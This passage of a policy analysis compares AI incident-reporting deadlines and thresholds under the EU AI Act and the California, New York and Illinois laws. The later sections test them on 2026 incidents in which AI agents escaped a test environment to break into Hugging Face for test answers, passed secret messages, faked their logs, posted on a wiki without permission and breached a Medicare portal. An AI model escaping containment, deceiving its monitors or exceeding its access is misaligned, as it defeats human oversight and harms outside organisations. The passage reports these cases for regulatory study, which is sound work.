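Article 73 also lacks two useful provisions of Article 87. Under Article 87, a manufacturer that is unsure whether an incident is reportable must report it anyway, within the normal deadline, which removes the incentive to stay unsure. It can also agree with the authorities to send periodic summaries of similar incidents with a known cause instead of individual reports. This reduces the large number of trivial reports that opponents of low thresholds fear.

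The device deadlines may change. In December 2025, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) set out to cut the administrative burden of the device rules. According to Arthur Cox's *MDR IVDR overview of the Commission's December 2025 proposed amendments*, the proposal would extend the 15-day deadline to 30 days for certain serious incidents. If that becomes law without a matching change to Article 73, some AI providers will have half as long to report as device makers.

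The state deadlines also resemble the cyber rules. Illinois and CIRCIA both tie a 72-hour deadline to a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so they share more than the number. The 24-hour deadlines are less alike, because CIRCIA's follows a ransom payment and the state one follows a danger to life. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* likens the Illinois structure to state data-breach laws, but this is a lawyer's comparison, not evidence that legislators drew on those laws.

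Borrowing among the states is better documented. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says the Illinois law "largely tracks" those of California and New York. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents 72 hours as an improvement on California's 15 days, but that comparison does not explain why New York chose 72. Fisher Phillips reports that the number was among the most contentious points in the negotiations.

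### A worked example

At 09:00 on Monday 1 February 2027, a developer learns that an intruder altered its model's weights and that a person died as a result. The model is a systemic-risk model, the developer has signed the Code of Practice, and all three state laws apply. The first reports are due as follows:

- **New York and Illinois:** Thursday 4 February at 09:00
- **Code of Practice, for the cybersecurity breach:** Saturday 6 February
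- **Code of Practice, for the death:** Thursday 11 February
- **California:** Tuesday 16 February

If the altered model is still running and could kill someone else, the developer must also alert a suitable authority in each state by 09:00 on Tuesday 2 February. A call to the police may not replace the later report to the state office, so the developer should plan to make both.

The deadline falls on Saturday 6 February. Under the EU's general rule on time limits, a period of days that ends on a Saturday extends to the next working day, here Monday 8 February. It is unclear whether that rule covers a voluntary code, so filing by Saturday is safer. If the developer files one report on 6 February covering both the breach and the death, its first update is due by 6 March. If it resolves the incident on 15 March, the final report is due by 14 May.

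Now suppose the developer learns of the intrusion on 1 February but hears of the death only at 09:00 on Monday 22 February. The state laws require a report of tampering with weights only once it causes death or injury, so their deadlines would run from 22 February. Reports would be due in New York and Illinois by 25 February and in California by 9 March. The Code's five-day deadline applies to the breach itself, so it would probably still run from 1 February.

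### How deadlines fail

The best evidence on late filing comes from medical devices. In *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025) examined about 4.4 million manufacturer reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. They compared the date each manufacturer said it had learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report.

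Manufacturers filed 71% of the reports within 30 days, 4.5% between 31 and 180 days, and 9.1% after 180 days, according to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*. The rest had missing or invalid dates. BMJ Group counts them in its headline figure of over 1.2 million reports not filed on time, but the study confirmed only about 600,000 as late, including 1,004 reports of deaths.

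Two thirds of the late reports arrived after day 180, so most would still have been late if the FDA had allowed 180 days instead of 30. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports, which suggests the problem lies more with particular companies than with an impossible deadline. The true record may be worse, because manufacturers themselves supply the date they became aware of the event, from which the deadline runs.

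Everhart and colleagues could not determine why manufacturers filed late. According to MedTech Dive, they concluded that filing on time was feasible and recommended warning letters and follow-up enforcement. They thought weak enforcement may lead manufacturers to believe that the FDA will tolerate lateness.

A company can also face several reporting deadlines for one event. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026) describes a panel held in July 2026 by the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of the US Congress. Participants from financial services said that a single incident would have to be reported within 72 hours to the credit union regulator, within 24 to 72 hours under the proposed CIRCIA rule and within four business days under securities rules. Each set of rules defines a reportable incident differently. The panel had only six industry representatives, all from organisations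 that had already commented on such rules, so it shows that the requirements overlap but not how much the overlap costs.

A shared form would remove some of the work, but it wouldn't help with deadlines that start running at different moments. Ampyx Cyber notes that electric utilities can already use the Department of Energy's form for one mandatory cyber report to file another. Similarly, in New York and Illinois, a developer may comply by meeting an equivalent federal reporting standard if the state designates one.

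A report filed on time may still contain little information. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined 943 FDA reports on AI-enabled devices and found extensive missing data in key fields, counting entries of "No information" as missing. The state AI laws require little detail. An Illinois developer must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" describing it. Illinois, California and New York let developers amend their reports later but do not require it, so the second stage of staged reporting is optional. A drafter could fix this with one sentence requiring a fuller report within, say, 30 days.

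### Rules with no clock

Many AI reporting rules have no deadline. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveys the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no developer of frontier models. The survey leaves out the United States and China, and its data run to 30 July 2026. It covers guidance, strategies and unfinished bills as well as laws in force.

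Of the 27 provisions in the survey that require or recommend incident reporting, only six set a specific deadline. Three of the six are European: Article 73, the amendment that applies its deadlines to reports made to the AI Office, and the Code of Practice. Two Indian cybersecurity guidelines allow six hours, and a Brazilian resolution on AI in the courts allows 72 hours. The other provisions use words such as "promptly" and "timely", leave the period to a later rule or another regime, or don't mention timing. No instrument from outside the EU and its member states ties a deadline to a defined level of severity.

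Schwab and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they argue that a company cannot breach a reporting duty if the rule sets no period for it. A company that told the AI Office about a death a year afterwards would struggle to show that it had reported without undue delay. Reports that arrive after three weeks are harder to judge, because the company can plausibly say it was still investigating and the regulator has no fixed deadline to cite. In addition, 19 of the 27 provisions state no consequence for failing to report.

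## Testing the thresholds on the AI incidents of 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased one, in a closed environment. Agents running on these models got out and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. Nobody was hurt, but according to OpenAI's account in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), the agents reached a limited amount of private data.

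The New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect, so the break-in tested California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act.

### California's fourth category, element by element

Three of California's four categories of critical safety incident require actual harm of a kind that did not occur here. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer. Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Arnold and Llerena (2026) analyzed the elements of this fourth category in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*.

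This element requires the model to have used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, which looks deceptive, but they may only have been using every available means to solve the task. Arnold and Llerena noted that nothing public showed whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. In late August, an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research produced evidence that they had. Agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Faking a log is fairly clearly deceptive, so the case that this element is met looks much stronger now than it did in July.

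The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to provoke it. OpenAI was evaluating the models to measure their hacking ability on a set task, not to see whether they would attack a real company. Arnold and Llerena think this element is arguably met. OpenAI could respond that a test that rewards break-ins was always likely to produce one.

Finally, the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena find the hardest element to satisfy. Autonomous hacking makes a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in capability, and a break-in that injured no one and caused little financial loss falls far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The statute's definition of catastrophic risk does expressly mention models that carry out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, but someone still has to judge whether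 this attack made a far larger one more likely.

A developer owes a report only if every element is present, so doubt about one is enough to justify not filing. Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. They also object to the design of the category, because many of the facts it depends on come out only in the investigation that a report is supposed to prompt. For example, outsiders learned about the faked logs weeks after SB 53's 15-day deadline, which would have passed on 5 August even if OpenAI discovered the incident as late as 21 July.

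California's officials took the same view. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Snow spoke before the investigators published their findings, and the answer might be less clear today. But *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that no AI breakout had clearly met the threshold in the state laws by 30 November.

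Legislators chose this narrow threshold. A California Assembly committee analysis lists an amendment to SB 53 that limits some categories to incidents that actually result in harm. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reports that lawmakers narrowed a duty to report hacking to cases of physical harm. The earlier wording may not have covered a model that attacks somebody else. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but has since called for a stronger SB 53. California's attorney general has announced an investigation into the hack.

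### The same break-in under the EU AI Act

OpenAI did report the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. It is disputed whether it had to.

The case for a duty to report is weak on a literal reading of Article 3(49). The break-in killed nobody and disrupted no critical infrastructure, and no public account describes serious damage to property. The remaining ground is a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights. Data protection law arguably contains such duties, and *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (HSF Kramer, 2026) explains that an attack without a human attacker can still be a personal data breach. But the private data involved was limited, and the European Commission's draft guidance, though written for high-risk AI systems, says that interference with rights should be large-scale to count.

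The Code of Practice supports a broader reading. It sets a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, which makes little sense unless such a breach can be a serious incident in itself. The Commission also says in guidelines that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta point out that the guidelines are not binding. OpenAI signed the Code and says it learned of the break-in only after Hugging Face's disclosure, so its five days would have ended on 21 July at the earliest. But a voluntary code cannot broaden a statutory definition, and a company that had not signed could rely on the narrower text.

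Bastians and Herbosch consider the break-in reportable. The best support for this is probably how the Code and the guidelines treat cybersecurity breaches, but that would not support the same conclusion about an incident in which the agents did not break into anything.

Even if a cyberattack counts as a serious incident, the Act may not cover the model that carried it out. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market, and Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in likely falls outside the reporting duty for both reasons. OpenAI has said the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model it never released. The case is less clear for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also played a role. OpenAI would owe Article 55 duties for that model if it was on the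 EU market at the time, but the test was still internal.

The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, so it is a poor fit for agents that escaped into the real world.

The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model, including testing like OpenAI's, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. This stretches the ordinary meaning of the phrase, which normally involves supplying a product to somebody. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, replied that a case-by-case approach "is not enough for legal certainty". He added that the Act would need an update if the exemption did exclude such escapes from it.

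The exemption is hard to defend as reporting policy. Küsters notes that developers run their most demanding capability tests before release, and that independent aviation investigators cover test flights as well as certified operations.

OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Claude model had entered three outside organisations during tests, both gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office judged these insufficient and used its new powers to send both companies formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In a speech on 14 October, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said such requests cover subjects including security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

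On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission treated them that way, it could fine OpenAI without deciding whether the break-in was a serious incident.

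### A wiki, a software registry and a health portal

In May 2026, thousands of OpenAI agents began writing on a dormant German wiki for software developers. They had permission to read the site but not to post on it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). Over two months they left about 18,000 posts, mostly to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers published the story on 4 September, and OpenAI confirmed it the next day. Reuters reported that the company's leadership had known for weeks.

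The agents stole nothing, and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that this kind of event has no obvious deadline under the Code. Under the Code, signatories should consider near misses when they reassess their own risks, as Hennis (2026) notes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, but they only have to report serious incidents.

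It is not clear whether OpenAI reported the wiki. Asked about it on 7 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, but would not say when. The Next Web took this to mean a report on the wiki. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published eleven days later, states that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face break-in but not the wiki. Regnier may have meant the Hugging Face report. These incident reports are not public, so outsiders cannot easily check.

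Euractiv reported mainly on RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. In September, independent researchers said that OpenAI agents had targeted it in May, including by trying to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. The Commission told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. If OpenAI is right, there was probably nothing to report. If the researchers are right, the five-day deadline might apply, though perhaps not to an attempt that failed. The AI Office would have to investigate to find out which account is true.

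In June, an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government didn't hear about it until September. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach, then wrote to a general public inbox. The company therefore seems to have taken about two months to notice the breach. None of the EU or state thresholds clearly covers the event, and a report under those rules would have gone to Brussels or Sacramento, not Canberra. OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation, which staged reporting would have required.

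### Who decides and who notices

In all of these cases, OpenAI was the first to decide whether the event was reportable. If it decides that an event falls below the threshold, the authority receives nothing to review. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A lack of reports could mean that no critical safety incident has happened or that companies read the definition narrowly. Euractiv suspects that OpenAI reads the EU rule narrowly, since the company reported only what appears to be its most serious incident.

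Outside investigators can correct this only as far as the company lets them. METR and Redwood Research examined the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how the company handled the failure.

Others also often discovered the incidents before OpenAI did, or at least disclosed them first. Hugging Face detected the break-in itself, and independent researchers uncovered the wiki and RubyGems activity. OpenAI's reporting deadlines could not start until it knew of an event.

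### Better triggers, and the objections to them

Arnold and Llerena would make companies report model theft and loss of control even when nobody is harmed. They would also require reports of unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or failures of safety and security. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, would add near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Such rules might have helped in May, when OpenAI detected irregular activity. A report at that point could have let an authority ask questions before the agents reached Hugging Face.

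A wide trigger could produce too many reports, and California's emergency office has already said that it does not want every cybersecurity incident reported. Arnold and Llerena reply that the state laws require very little in each report, so a wide trigger adds little work for companies, and that lawmakers can keep the narrow categories for more demanding disclosures. This addresses the companies' workload better than the office's, because its staff would still have to read the reports. "Unexpected" is also a weak test, because the company knows best what it expected.

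A fixed list of reportable events for AI, like aviation's, might include a model that reaches the internet from a closed environment, one that enters or writes to an outside system without permission, and one that falsifies its own logs. The second entry alone would have covered the Hugging Face, wiki and Medicare incidents without requiring anyone to define deception. Whether the RubyGems incident was reportable would still depend on the disputed facts.

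Ortega (2025), in *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats*, argues for treating frontier AI development as a "security-critical" sector, like aviation and civilian nuclear power, with an incident regime required by law. But that regime begins after deployment, so it appears not to cover an unreleased model like the one mainly responsible at Hugging Face. A list for AI would have to cover internal use as well.

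AI agents keep producing new kinds of events, so any list would soon need additions. Arnold and Llerena would let an agency refine the reporting duty by rule, without waiting for the legislature. A drafter could also combine a list with a general clause for unforeseen dangerous events. That clause would bring back some of the guesswork, but only for events outside the list.

Companies could also publish the criteria for when staff must report an event to management and to the authorities. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, already has a section on triage and external reporting of critical safety incidents. SB 53 gives such criteria some force, because a large developer that does not follow its published framework can face a penalty. But companies write their own criteria, and the threat of a penalty gives them a reason to keep their promises vague, so a regulator would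 need to set what the criteria must cover at a minimum.

For internal models, Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reports. They cite METR's argument that a regular schedule saves time and removes the incentive to rush an assessment just before a release. Governments would also learn from such reports about models that the public cannot yet use. But the reports come late. A quarterly report covering April to June would have arrived in July at the earliest, about when the Hugging Face break-in became public. Arnold and Llerena accept that the most severe incidents need a rapid response, and they suggest staged reporting where a full report would get in the way of fixing the problem.

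None of these triggers works if nobody notices the event or nobody can tell whose agent was responsible. GovAI therefore recommends more reliable ways of attributing agents to their developers, rules on what data developers must preserve, and independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It also recommends piloting safe harbours, which give companies some legal protection if they report early and candidly. A safe harbour could protect careless companies as well as honest ones, which is a good reason to start with a pilot. An AI rule could also exclude wilful or extremely reckless conduct from this protection, as aviation does.

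Under a voluntary framework that OpenAI introduced on 16 September 2026, any employee can flag a suspected case of misalignment, meaning model behaviour that the developer did not intend. The safety and alignment teams review each case. OpenAI promises to publish cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure and within twelve if they need a minor investigation. Staff who are overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

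The framework covers events that no law clearly makes reportable. Alongside it, OpenAI disclosed six new incidents, including some in which models concealed mistakes or uploaded files to public websites. The earliest happened in October 2025, about eleven months before the public learned of it.

OpenAI still decides what qualifies, and it can delay details for security or legal reasons. It says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators, which would help if a regulator then made them binding. The short deadlines also generally exclude complex incidents involving third parties, which matter most to outsiders and go on a slower track. Hugging Face, the wiki, RubyGems and Medicare were all third parties. For such incidents, OpenAI says only that it may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating.
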